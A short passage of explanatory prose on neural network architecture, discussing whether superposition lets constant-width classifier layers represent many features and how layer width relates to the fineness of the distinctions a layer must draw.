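Superposition would let a layer of constant width represent many more features. If late features are rare enough to share units, a designer could keep the width constant and let training pack them in. But no one has established how much sharing happens in real classifiers, and Cammarata doubts that it explains much.

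Constant width can work even if Cammarata is right and smaller networks learn broader features. The number of features would then depend on the width, so choosing the width to match the feature count would get the order backwards. A designer would first have to decide how fine the distinctions in a layer should be. Sorting photographs into animals and vehicles doesn't require separate units for hatchbacks and saloons, but telling car models apart probably does. Widening the early layers would be an indirect way to get those units.
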